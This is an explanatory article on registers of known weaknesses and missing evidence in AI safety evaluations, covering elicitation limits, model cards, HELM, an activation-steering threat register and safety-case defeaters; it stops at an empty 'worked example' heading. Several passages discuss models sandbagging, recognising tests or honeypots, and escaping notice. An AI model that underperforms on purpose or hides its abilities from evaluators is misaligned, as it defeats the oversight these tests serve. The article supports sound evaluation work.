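# Registers of known weaknesses and missing evidence in AI safety research

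## What are these registers, and where did they come from?

Some AI safety researchers and developers publish an itemised list of flaws and missing evidence alongside a measurement or a claim about safety. Each entry describes one flaw or gap and what they did about it. The practice has no settled name or format. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses the term "uncertainty registers", while others use "limitations registers" or "evidence gaps". Engineers who build formal safety arguments call the individual doubts "defeaters". The lists serve readers who have some reason to doubt the claim. Related practices existed earlier in science, safety engineering and the documentation of machine-learning models.

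A small invented case will do to introduce the terms. A developer gives a language model forty exercises in finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model solves two. The developer concludes that the model would give an unskilled attacker no meaningful help in breaking into a company's network, and adds three entries underneath:

- Eight of the forty exercises contain errors that make them impossible to solve. *Status: fixed; the score now covers the other thirty-two.*
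- The model had one attempt at each exercise, with basic tools. *Status: accepted for this release.*
- Nobody checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose. *Status: not tested.*

The developer's conclusion is a safety claim, which states that a system, or some use of it, is safe enough in a specified respect. The faulty exercises and the single attempt are known weaknesses, meaning flaws or limits in a measurement or argument that its own authors have identified. The absent check for deliberate underperformance is missing evidence, meaning a test, check or piece of data that the claim needs but that is missing because nobody carried it out, the attempt failed, or the reader cannot access it. The whole list is a register if someone maintains it and gives each weakness or gap its own entry and status.

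Most research papers have a limitations section in running prose rather than a register. Navaie, who works at Lancaster University, coded ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of keeping a system's goals compatible with human values) and found a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk in nine of them. In a separate audit of eight papers, scores for structured uncertainty registers were near zero. Both samples are tiny, and Navaie coded the ten papers alone, so the figures are only a first indication. Readers can count the entries in a register, ask about a particular one, and check a year later whether it has changed, whereas a paragraph of prose can run several doubts together and leave it unclear which ones the authors dealt with.

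A risk register is a different document with a similar name. Project managers and safety officers use it to list harms that could happen in the world, usually with a likelihood, a severity, an owner and a countermeasure. For the invented model, an entry might read "unskilled attacker uses the model to break into a hospital's network; likelihood low". Someone chose "low" because the model solved only two exercises, and the three entries in the register of weaknesses and missing evidence help a reader judge how far to trust that rating. A harm comes off a risk register when somebody has made it unlikely or tolerable, while a doubt about evidence is resolved when somebody runs the missing check, repairs the measurement or narrows the claim.

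### Why a failed test shows less than a passed one

Claims about performance need fewer such entries. If a developer reports that a model solved 60% of a set of problems, the solved problems are the evidence, and anyone with the problems and the model can check. Safety claims usually have to rule out failures. Navaie describes the contrast as between showing what a system can do and showing what nobody, including hostile users, can make it do, even under conditions the test left out. If a system scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the 0.1% of failures is more informative to a safety reader than the score, because the safety claim has to rule those failures out.

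In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) apply this to tests of dangerous capabilities. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They argue that when a model finds a class of security flaw or manipulates a person in a controlled setting, the evaluators know for certain that it can do at least that much, which gives them a lower bound on its capabilities. Even a lower bound needs careful interpretation outside the laboratory. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set, and the model may do much better on them than its score would indicate.

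A failed test does not establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have succeeded. Further training or better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a problem in steps) might turn a failure into a success. Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of a program's allotted memory). Researchers on a project named Naptime then put the same model in new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities at the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The model is now old, but the example still shows that a low score may reflect the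 testing method rather than the limit of a model's abilities.

Elementary probability gives the asymmetry a compact form. Let *m* be the miss rate, the chance that a test fails to bring out a capability that the model really has. Assume for simplicity that a model without the capability never passes. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of the capability after a failed test = *m* × odds before the test

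A pass settles the matter whatever the value of *m*. After a failure everything depends on it. A reader who started at even odds ends at about a 5% chance that the capability is there if *m* is 0.05, and at about 41% if *m* is 0.7. (The simplifying assumption can break down too: a model that met the answers in training may pass without the skill, so claims about presence need caveats of their own.)

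A test that finds nothing is therefore some evidence of absence, and with a low enough miss rate, *m*, it would be good evidence. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for signs of danger, concedes this in a footnote to *The Evals Gap* (2024). But nobody knows *m*, and Apollo Research adds that evaluators have no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried". It compares the problem with jailbreaking, the use of clever prompts to get round a model's refusals. Developers search for jailbreaks before release and presumably conclude that few are left, but users then find one within hours or days.

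This is the best argument for publishing the register along with the score. A reader who knows only that the model solved two exercises cannot estimate the miss rate. A reader who also knows that the model had one attempt and basic tools, and remembers how GPT-4 Turbo improved with more attempts and better tools, should estimate a high miss rate, and the safety claim then loses much of its support.

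Apollo Research had met this difficulty in its own work. It tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, and got results it considered noteworthy but found hard to turn into clear conclusions or concrete recommendations for the developer. It gave three reasons: researchers had barely begun to define capability thresholds and design tests for them; even with a clear threshold, the evidence might be too limited or too hard to interpret; and the testers might not have elicited everything the model could do. Two of these reasons have no counterpart in the invented register. Its entries all concern how the exercises went, and none addresses whether two solved exercises, or twenty, is the level at which an attacker starts to benefit.

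Barnett and Thiergart do allow that an evaluation that finds no dangerous capability could support a safety claim if the worry is misuse by people. The evaluators then need only be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. They may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it (train it further) for the dangerous task. If evaluators with those advantages can't get the model to do the task, an outsider probably can't either. This inference fails if the attackers obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Barnett and Thiergart doubted that companies could keep weights from a determined state. They also judged it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important lines of attack or drew out too little of what the models could do. A register for a misuse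 claim should therefore record which attackers the evaluators had in mind, what access the evaluators had, and how well the developer guards the weights.

The exception does not cover a system that pursues harmful aims of its own. The relevant limit is then the capability the system can draw out of itself, which may be more than any tester can, and the system may also "sandbag", or perform badly on purpose when it recognises a test. Some researchers propose fine-tuning as a remedy. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it might work where people can supply training examples, as with known software vulnerabilities, but no one can train a model on kinds of attack that no one has discovered. They have a similar reservation about honeypots, which are staged situations where a model could do harm and apparently escape notice. A model that does harm in one reveals something about itself, but a model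 that does not may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

Developers have also used current models' failures on tests to support safety claims about models that do not exist yet. They reason that an easier "precursor" ability will appear before the dangerous one, so if a model lacks the precursor, they can safely keep training until the next round of tests. Barnett and Thiergart object that this assumes a precursor exists, that evaluators can measure it, and that it appears early enough. If the gap between the two abilities is shorter than the interval between tests, or if one advance produces both at once, the warning comes too late or never comes. Safety claims of this sort become outdated as training continues, and so do the register entries that qualify them.

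The two sources disagree about how far more work can close such gaps. Apollo Research argued that more money, people and time would solve all the problems it described. It objected that tests existed for only a few of the threats in any given area, so they served as spot checks. Barnett and Thiergart hold that the missing upper bound is a fundamental limit of any approach that infers capability from observed behaviour, and that more thorough testing cannot remove it. Their argument is stronger for autonomous systems, since extra staff do not help with a model that can detect when it is being tested. Apollo Research's optimism looks reasonable for narrow misuse claims, because the miss rate there depends largely on effort and access. The dispute affects how to read a register, because some entries describe work that nobody has done yet and others describe doubts that no amount of the present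 kind of testing would settle. If both are marked "open", a reader may expect them all to close in time.

In an earlier paper, Barnett and Thiergart argued that developers should declare and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A register does part of that job, but it cannot list a threat that nobody has imagined, and Barnett and Thiergart stress that evaluators only look for the capabilities they think of. A long register may mean careful authors, a weak study, or both, and readers can infer little from its length about what it omits.

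### Forerunners

The idea that researchers should open their results to criticism is much older than AI. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists hold each other to, including organised scepticism. He called it "a methodological and an institutional mandate", meaning that scientists suspend judgement and examine beliefs by empirical and logical criteria, and that the institution of science expects this of them whatever their temperament. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He thought fraud was rare because fellow experts can check the results. They can only do so if findings are shared, and another of his norms forbids keeping findings secret.

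Merton warned that experts have more incentive to evade the norms of science when they address lay people who cannot check their claims, and when qualified peers lose control over them. An AI company that reports on its own product is in much the same situation. Merton did not, however, ask authors to draw up the case against themselves.

The physicist Richard Feynman (1974) shifted the burden of reporting weaknesses to the author. In *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation address at the California Institute of Technology, he asked researchers doing an experiment to "report everything that you think might make it invalid", including other causes that could explain the result. He also asked them to describe the explanations they had already eliminated, and the experiments they had used to do so, so that others could see for themselves. For a register, this means publishing the closed entries along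 with the open ones.

Feynman expected researchers to do more than avoid false statements. His example was an advertisement claiming that Wesson Oil does not soak through food. The claim was true, he said, but no cooking oil soaks through food at the right temperature, and every oil does at another, including Wesson. The advertisement misled by implying that Wesson was different. A developer who truthfully reports that a model failed a test, but doesn't mention that it had only one attempt, can mislead readers in a similar way. Feynman also wanted researchers to decide to publish before they knew an experiment's result, because an argument always looks good when only the favourable results are published.

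Two of Feynman's stories also bear on how people come to know of weaknesses. After Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron and got a value slightly too low, later experimenters approached the right value only in small steps. Feynman said they looked hard for a mistake when they got a number well above Millikan's, and less hard when their number was close to his. An honest list of known weaknesses can go wrong in the same way if the people compiling it search for flaws mainly in results they dislike. In the other story, as Feynman tells it, a psychologist named Young found in 1937 that rats in a maze were finding their way by the sound of the floor, and fixed this by setting the corridor in sand. Later experimenters neither used sand nor mentioned Young. He had published the weakness, but it wasn't recorded anywhere that the next person to use a maze was bound to see it.

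Merton returned to the subject in 1987 with the term "specified ignorance", meaning an explicit acknowledgement of what scientists do not yet know but need to know to make further progress. Feynman had been concerned mostly with doubts about existing results, whereas Merton's term covers evidence not yet gathered. Merton saw a well-described gap as a contribution because it gives the next researcher something definite to do. He thought the practice was nearly routine in some sciences, and wondered whether disciplines differ in how regularly they follow it.

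Neither writer proposed a form of record. Safety engineers had one in the hazard log, which firms in defence, rail and other dangerous industries keep while they design and run a system. Each hazard has a number, a description, the likely causes and consequences, the measures against it, the person responsible and a status. An entry closes only when someone can point to evidence that the measures work. The log stays in use after the design is finished, because new hazards appear as firms operate and modify the system. Its entries describe harms in the world, as a risk register's do, but registers of weaknesses borrow its method of record-keeping.

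Safety engineers have also long dealt with doubts about evidence. Navaie cites nuclear regulators, who require continuous auditing of the assumptions behind a safety case and an explicit analysis of uncertainty rather than a single estimate. He also cites commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. He offers that number only as an analogy. AI developers have no comparable record of past failures to calculate such a rate from, and the systems they test keep changing.

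Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), a group made up mostly of Google researchers, gave machine learning a standard place for caveats in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019. They proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page document in nine sections, the last of which is "Caveats and Recommendations". Its prompts cover whether the results suggest further testing, whether the evaluation data left out any relevant group, and what an ideal evaluation dataset would contain. The last prompt is in effect a request to specify missing evidence. On their sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, they noted that the evaluation did not capture race or skin type, although other researchers had reported unequal errors across those categories, and that the data sorted everyone as male or not male. They wrote that the ideal dataset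 would also record skin type, camera details and lighting. Their second sample card, for the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for rudeness, includes the caveat that the artificial test sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments.

An earlier section of the card is perhaps more useful than the caveats field. In it, developers list the factors that could plausibly change the model's performance, then list the factors they report on, and explain any difference. A blank caveats field may mean that the developers had no caveats or that they didn't think about it, but readers can compare the two lists to see what was left out.

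Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card is only as accurate as its creators are honest, and they did not expect cards to be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones any time soon. They recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing as well. The caveats field has been little used in at least one large setting. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that only 0.3% of 378 sampled cards on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, had a section with that title, or about one card.

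Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, built the comparison of two lists into the design of their benchmark, HELM. The Stanford group began with a taxonomy of what someone might want to measure, made up of scenarios (each a combination of task, domain and language) and metrics such as accuracy, fairness and toxicity. They then chose the part they could carry out, sixteen core scenarios and seven kinds of metric, and measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs. Anything in the taxonomy but not in the benchmark is missing by definition. Researchers who work this way do not have to rely on memory or candour to find their omissions, at least if the taxonomy is good.

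A section titled "What is missing" lists the gaps that the group thought most pressing. They had not covered clinical, financial or educational text, or languages other than English. They also had not tested planning, or the use of models for spam and fraud. The reasons varied. The group said it had overlooked one family of tasks, writing text from structured data. Some models had come out too close to publication to be tested. Google and DeepMind had described several prominent models without giving outsiders access to them, and other companies might be running models they had never disclosed. When an entry gives the reason for a gap, readers know whom to ask about it, because the group can repair its own oversights but access depends on the companies.

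Liang and colleagues kept a separate section for limitations of what they did measure. They had drawn the worked examples in their prompts with only three random seeds and used at most 1,000 test items per dataset, so some differences between models might be due to chance. They also could not establish how many of the test questions had been in the models' training data. The two sections correspond roughly to missing evidence and known weaknesses, but they overlap. Under missing metrics, the group acknowledges measuring toxicity with Perspective API despite its established flaws, which also weaken the group's own results. Four years earlier, one of the first model cards had described the limits of the tests used to evaluate that classifier.

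HELM measures performance in general and does not claim that any model is safe. Subtracting what it tested from its taxonomy reveals only gaps that fit within the taxonomy. HELM leaves out the properties of larger systems that contain a language model, such as physical safety in a robot, and it describes its priorities among the gaps as deeply subjective.

### The sceptical reviewers

Several groups in AI safety play the role of Merton's fellow experts, and they differ in what they can see. Conference and journal referees read the paper before publication, and some venues require authors to discuss limitations. Referees seldom have the model or the time to rerun an experiment, so they mostly judge whether the stated weaknesses are the right ones and whether the conclusions are consistent with them.

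Independent evaluators such as Apollo Research run their own tests, often by agreement with the developer, and so can replace a "not tested" with a result. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do similar work. The institute tests some advanced models before release and may see material that the public does not. Both kinds of evaluator depend on the access that developers grant. Auditors, in the strict sense, compare a developer's claims or procedures with a standard and report whether they conform. Barnett and Thiergart want auditors to have the same access as the developer's own staff, including fine-tuning and versions of the model without safety training. They suggest that outsiders test first, the developer tests next, and the outsiders then review the developer's tests and follow up.

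Such checking appears to be rare in the published literature. None of the ten papers in Navaie's sample cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%. When Apollo Research reported OpenAI's safety rating of o1-preview and Anthropic's of its Claude 3 models, it added a footnote to each saying that nobody outside the company had verified it.

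Public critics need no one's permission, but they usually have only the published record to work from. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), an academic critique, ranks HELM among the better large benchmarks and credits its creators with systematically describing their missing scenarios and metrics, but concludes that HELM does not give a robust picture of what models can do or what risks they pose. Some of its objections, such as the narrow range of sources for the summarisation tests, were already in the HELM paper. It also explains that HELM has only one dataset for sentiment analysis because its creators wanted contrast sets (groups of examples with small edits that change the correct answer), which take a long time to make.

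## What does a register contain, and how is one built?

A critic who works from the published record can use only what each entry contains. The entry "one attempt at each exercise, with basic tools" describes a weakness but doesn't show which conclusion it affects, in which direction the error runs, how large it might be or whether anyone plans to address it. Seven fields would supply this information: the claim affected, the weakness, the likely direction and size of the error, the evidence for it, what would resolve it, its disposition (the recorded outcome, such as fixed or accepted) and the date.

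### The fields of an entry

Each entry should name the claim it affects, because a report usually makes several claims and a weakness may damage only one of them. For example, faulty exercises distort a score but have little bearing on whether the model was hiding its abilities. Naming the claim also requires authors to write it out, so readers can see when several entries bear on the same sentence of the conclusion. The description of the weakness should be specific enough for a stranger to check. A second team would know what to change if an entry said "one attempt, no debugger", but not if it said only "limited elicitation".

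Direction is especially important for a safety claim. A test that understates what a model can do makes the model look safer than it is, while authors may reasonably leave an overstatement uncorrected because it makes the safety claim look weaker than it is. The size may be a number, a range or "unknown", which is a legitimate answer but often an alarming one. The evidence field shows whether someone has measured the flaw or only suspects it. It can include a pilot run, a log file or a theoretical argument, if the authors label the argument as theoretical.

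An unsigned project page, *Known limits*, has a good example of how to state what would resolve a weakness. The project concerns activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it generates text, to change its behaviour in a chosen way, such as making it refuse fewer requests. Most of the project's major results came from a single model, OLMoE. The page names three other models on which to repeat the strongest result, and it sets the pass marks and the consequence of failure in advance. For instance, the direction of the effect must stay the same, and the safe strength of steering must agree to within a factor of 1.5. If any test fails, the project must restrict its claims to models of OLMoE's type. The page contrasts this with leaving the matter as "a vague future wish".

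An entry's disposition may be "fixed", "accepted", "reported in the text" or "not tested". "Accepted" needs a reason because it is a decision. Each entry should also give the dates when the authors wrote it and last changed it. Readers can use the first date to check whether the authors already knew the result, and the second to check whether the entry still describes the current model. *Known limits* has no date, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone has since run the tests it defers.

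### An invented register

The register below is invented. It extends the earlier example, in which a model solved two of forty exercises and a developer concluded from this that the model would give an unskilled attacker no meaningful help. The developer ran the test on 10 March.

| Claim affected | Weakness or gap | Direction and size | Evidence | What would resolve it | Disposition | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
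| The score | Eight of the forty exercises are impossible to solve | Understates ability: 5% instead of 6% | Two engineers failed with the answer key in hand | Drop or repair the eight | Fixed: the score is now 2 out of 32 | Written 12 March, changed 14 March |
| The score reflects the model's ability | One attempt at each exercise, no debugger | Understates ability, perhaps threefold | Pilot on eight exercises: ten attempts and a debugger raised the number solved from one to three | Repeat all 32 with ten attempts and a debugger | Accepted, for lack of time | Written 3 March, changed 20 March |
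| The score reflects the model's ability | Nobody checked whether the model underperformed on purpose | Understates ability if it did; size unknown | None | Train the model further on similar exercises and test it again | Not tested | Written 3 March |
| The score reflects the model's ability | Solutions to three exercises were online before training | Overstates ability: without the three, 1 out of 29, or 3% | Web search; the model solved one of the three | Write replacements | Accepted: the error runs against the safety claim | Written 15 March |
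| "No meaningful help" | Nobody knows how many solved exercises amount to real help for a novice | Unknown in both directions | No study links scores to what novices achieve | Trial of novices with and without the model | Reported in the text | Written 20 March |

These entries suggest that a fair score is between 3% and 19%. The model solved 3% if the exercises with published solutions do not count, and it would solve about six of the 32 exercises, or 19%, if the pilot's threefold gain held for all of them. The score could be far higher if the model was holding back. But no score between 3% and 19% can show whether the developer's conclusion is right while nobody knows how many solved exercises would help a novice. If there is money for only one more experiment, it should probably go to the trial with novices.

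Only the dates show whether an entry was made before or after the result was known. The developer recorded the single attempt and the missing check for underperformance a week before the test, so nobody could have picked those two entries to suit the result. But the developer decided to accept the single attempt ten days after the test, when it already knew that the score was low.

### Pinto's threat register

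The most elaborate published register probably belongs to the preprint *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026). Pinto asked whether a steering dose calibrated in chat has the same effect when the model runs as an agent, using tools over many turns. He raised the dose step by step in both settings, for eight combinations of a model and a direction (towards refusal or away from it), and compared the doses that produced half the full effect. Under his direction, an AI system wrote the experimental plans, built the measuring code, ran the experiments and scored the results. Pinto says this automation is why he used an elaborate system of checks.

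Pinto calls the possible flaws in his study threats, and he argues for listing them before any results arrive. Authors who write a limitations section afterwards can leave out flaws that their data exposed, and a reviewer cannot tell an honest section from one with self-serving omissions. He therefore fixed a list of 21 headings before the paid stage of the experiments. The list later grew to 66 headings, but nothing tied it to the paper, and an earlier manuscript named five of them. A reader could not have known whether the other 61 had merged into other points, had become irrelevant or had been left out because they were inconvenient.

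His remedy was a table with one row for every heading and exactly one disposition in each row.

| Disposition | Meaning | Headings |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix | The appendix states the threat | 51 |
| Body | The main text states the threat | 4 |
| Container | A group title; the headings under it hold the content | 4 |
| Scope | A boundary of the claim, such as the behaviours tested, and not a defect | 3 |
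| Moot | A threat to an experiment that never ran | 3 |
| Did not materialise | The threat did not arise | 1 |

Four of the 66 headings are only group titles, so 62 have content of their own. A larger drawback is that 55 of the dispositions give only a location. A reader who sees "Appendix" knows where to find the threat, but needs the short note in the same row, and often the appendix as well, to learn whether Pinto fixed it, accepted it or left it open.

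The moot rows keep doubts on file after the occasion for them has passed. Pinto had designed an experiment, at a cost of about $205, to find out whether editing the agent's prompt format would change the half-effect dose. He did not launch it because a free preliminary check found no usable way to rank the edits in any of six conditions. He kept three threats to the experiment word for word so that anyone who runs it later will have them. One is that an auditor can look for differences in information between the edited and unedited prompts but can never prove that there are none.

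A program enforces the link between the table and the text. Each row names a section, which must exist and contain a marker for that threat, so authors cannot satisfy the register just by filling it in. Pinto counts a broken pointer as a defect and the loss of a heading from the frozen list as a more serious failure. He built a similar table to check that the paper describes the procedure for every study he had planned in advance. At an early count, 31 of 44 plans had no such description anywhere a reviewer would read. In the final count, all 47 had one. A row in this second table can defer to a document that does not exist yet, but it becomes a defect as soon as the document appears.

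"Did not materialise" has the strictest rule, because an author hiding a weakness would use much the same words. Pinto requires such a row to cite a results file and the accompanying text to explain what the study lost because the problem never arose. The one such row concerns his fear that for some models he could establish only a one-sided limit on the shift in dose, which is weaker evidence than a two-sided interval. The results file lists no such limit for any of the eight fits, because the part of the study that would have produced them yielded no usable case. That part was meant to get answers for models where an older measure gives none. Pinto calls this outcome worse than the threat itself. Without the required citation and explanation, readers would have thought the study had avoided a problem, when it had failed to answer one of its own questions.

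Pinto ends by claiming that the list a reviewer sees is the one that existed before he knew which threats the data would let him avoid. This can be true of only 21 of the 66 headings (32%), because he added the other 45 later. He could not have written some of those earlier. One records that a verdict reversed when adding a sixth case to the five in the original analysis raised the spread of a measurement from 2.68 to 21.74. Another records that nobody had ever run the project's automated checks together. The table has no dates and does not mark the original 21, so a reader cannot tell them from the additions.

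Pinto was right to add the later entries, because a researcher who discovers a flaw along with the data ought to report it, and stopping at 21 would have been less honest. But only the 21 early headings protect against selective omission, since he wrote them without knowing the results and his program would flag the removal of any of them. The other 45 are disclosures that he chose to make, and nobody can tell from the table whether he made all that were due. A column of dates would have shown which headings were early and which were late. He was familiar with the distinction, since he labels individual studies elsewhere in the paper as post-data or post-hoc.

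The table has no columns for direction and size either, even where Pinto had measured both. Two rows concern his only clear positive shift, in the model Llama-3.1-8B, where the agent needed a dose 1.013 units higher than the chat version did (95% interval 0.777 to 1.273). The first row records that this interval is too narrow. Pinto's repaired calculation gives 0.760 to 1.295, which is about 8% wider and still excludes zero. The second records that he fitted the curves to every dose he had tested, although two of his own plans call for leaving out the highest ones. If those are left out, the shift is still positive but its interval includes zero, so the study no longer has a clear positive shift. (Pinto defends his choice by pointing out that the rule for using every dose was in force before any paid data existed.) Both rows have the disposition "appendix", so a reader who scans the register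 can't tell that the first is a minor correction and the second could undo a main result.

Pinto admits that the register omits any threat nobody on the project wrote down, so a perfect score means only that the paper covers threats the project's members already knew about. He also admits that the program checks whether a section states the threat, but not whether the statement is adequate. He does not regard the register as a substitute for adversarial review.

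Pinto's own work supplies an example of each problem. One automated check was meant to confirm that a figure's caption still mentioned an important exclusion, but it read the wrong file. The deliberate error that should have exposed the failure went into the same wrong file, so everything passed while the caption in the paper lacked the exclusion. An adversarial review later found the fault. The example of an inadequate statement comes from the preprint that this one replaced, where Pinto claimed that the effect of moving from chat to agents has "no universal sign" and conceded in the limitations section that the claim rested on a single model. In the later version he corrects a more basic mistake. In that model the effect of steering had shrunk to 0.43 of its size in chat but had not reversed, and the ratio was positive for every model he measured. A program that looked only for a stated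 limitation would have passed the original text, even though the limitation it stated was not the main problem with the claim.

### Estimating what nobody listed

A second person can roughly estimate how many entries a register is missing by drawing up another list without seeing the first, then checking how much the two overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Software engineers adapted it to inspections, in which several people read the same document or program and list its defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that engineers use it to decide whether to stop inspecting. The more the inspectors' lists overlap, the fewer undiscovered defects probably remain.

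Suppose that the authors of an evaluation list 20 weaknesses, a reviewer lists 12, and 8 are on both lists. The authors have then found 8 of the reviewer's 12, or two thirds. If the reviewer's list is a fair sample of all the weaknesses, the authors' 20 are also about two thirds of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 12 / 8 = 30

The two lists together contain 20 + 12 − 8 = 24 of the estimated 30 weaknesses, so about six are on neither. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the calculation needs only three counts: the defects that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found, and those that both found. Here the counts are 12, 4 and 8, which give an estimate of 12 × 4 / 8 = 6 weaknesses on neither list.

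The estimate of six unlisted weaknesses is uncertain, partly because somebody has to decide which items on the two lists describe the same weakness, and authors and reviewers seldom use the same words. Two more matches would lower the estimate to two, while two fewer than the current eight would raise it to 14. Even with perfect matching, chance alone would give a 95% range from zero to about 13, on the usual approximation. *Predicting Defect Content* puts the minimum for suitable results at four inspectors, which is more than most research papers are likely to have.

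With more lists, the models can also allow for some weaknesses being easier to find than others and some people being better at finding them. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which covers software testing by large groups of outside workers, sorts the models into four types, according to whether they treat all bugs as equally easy to find and all testers as equally good at finding them. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear in only one batch. The model predicts 24 bugs in total, which would mean half are still missing.

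The estimate is too low when the people making the lists think alike. Suppose the evaluation has 60 weaknesses. Someone trained in machine learning could see 30 of them, but only someone who knows how attackers work could see the other 30. The authors and the reviewer are all machine-learning researchers. The authors find 20 of the 30 they could see, and the reviewer, working independently, finds 12 of the same 30. On average, the two lists will share 30 × 20/30 × 12/30 = 8 weaknesses. These are the same three numbers as before, so the estimate is again 30, with six unlisted. In fact 36 are unlisted, and no one could tell that from the two lists.

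The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let *p* be the authors' chance of finding a particular weakness and *q* the reviewer's, and take averages over all the weaknesses. Then:

estimate ≈ true total × (average *p* × average *q*) / average of (*p* × *q*)

If *p* and *q* are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the estimate is about right. If the weaknesses that are easy for the authors to find are also easy for the reviewer, the average of *pq* is larger than the average of *p* times the average of *q*, and the estimate is too low. In the example the fraction is one half. Shared training, a shared employer or a shared reading list can всё have this effect, and two lists drafted with the same language model would presumably overlap for the same reason. The estimate is somewhat too low even when the authors and reviewer are strangers, because some weaknesses are so obvious that everyone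 lists them.

A reviewer who has read the authors' list distorts the estimate in a different way. Copying items from the list increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, while looking only for items the authors missed reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. This is a good reason for reviewers to make their own list before reading the authors' list.

A high estimate therefore deserves more attention than a low one. If a security engineer shared only two of 12 items with the authors, the formula would estimate 120 weaknesses in total. That figure would be rough, but the authors' list would clearly be far from complete, unless the two sides had described the same problems differently. A large overlap is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that the list is thorough or that both sides were trained to notice the same problems. The formula also counts every weakness equally,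 although six unlisted formatting errors in a table matter less than one unlisted reason to think that the model was holding back.

### Marking single numbers

Readers often copy a number from a table without the appendix that qualifies it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) puts the warning next to the number. The paper is mainly a survey of 373 studies on the testing and safety of language models, but it also compares ten models on seven indicators, including general capability, resistance to attack over one attempt and over a hundred, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and privacy. A dagger marks 13 of the 70 scores as estimated, so readers can see that five of the seven scores for Grok 4 are estimates and that none of those for Claude Opus 4.5 is.

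The dagger contains much less than a full entry. It does not show the direction or likely size of the error, or how the authors arrived at the figure. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend analyzing how errors in the estimates would affect the results, but they do not report such an analysis.

A second table in the paper gives the source of each cell, and it disagrees with the daggers. It labels 27 cells "estimated" and another five "mixed", which means they combine reported and estimated figures. Nineteen of the 27 have no dagger in the table of scores. Ulurmak and Kurban call the two markings analytically distinct, because a composite score can mix both kinds of input. This may explain the five mixed cells, which do have daggers, but it doesn't obviously explain the 19. Of the 70 cells, 13 rest at least partly on estimates according to the daggers, and 32 according to the second table if the mixed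 cells are included.

The difference affects one of the paper's illustrations. Ulurmak and Kurban contrast the narrow range of capability scores, from 0.86 to 0.92, with the wide range for resistance to a hundred attempts, from 0.15 to 0.52. Llama 4's resistance score of 0.52 has no dagger, but the table of sources lists it as estimated. That table has reported values on this measure for only two of the ten models. Ulurmak and Kurban do caution that the comparison is illustrative and not a ranking.

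Any value calculated from a marked estimate also needs a mark. Ulurmak and Kurban state this rule for their daggers but don't always apply it. Their "core safety" average for Grok 4 has a dagger, but the averages for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 don't, although two of the four scores behind each of these two are marked as estimates. A short program could apply the rule to every value, much as Pinto's program looks for missing sections.

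## How do safety cases record the doubts that remain?

Safety engineering has a counterpart to Ulurmak and Kurban's rule that a value calculated from an estimate is itself an estimate. In a safety case, a doubt about one piece of evidence weakens every claim that depends on that evidence, up to the claim that the whole system is safe. Engineers therefore record each doubt at the point in the argument where it applies, and they have rules for how to treat the claims above it until someone resolves the doubt.

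### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A developer writing a safety case breaks one top claim into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expands Goemans and colleagues' published template about hacking. The template's top claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it: the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods, and it poses no risk of novel attacks. This is an "inability" argument, meaning that the model lacks the ability to do the harm. Barrett and colleagues expected such arguments to suffice only while models were fairly weak.

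One of the lower claims is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. It rests on three others: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the model goes offline within one more day. The total is seven only if no time passes between the stages. Barrett and colleagues state this assumption in the case as a separate "side-claim" so that critics can see and challenge it.

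A defeater is a specific reason why some part of the argument might be wrong. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, took three kinds from the literature on defeasible reasoning, which is reasoning that new information can overturn. In a short paper from 2013, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, illustrate them with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

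- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim: Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: Tweety is actually a bat.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference: Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is still too young.

### A worked example

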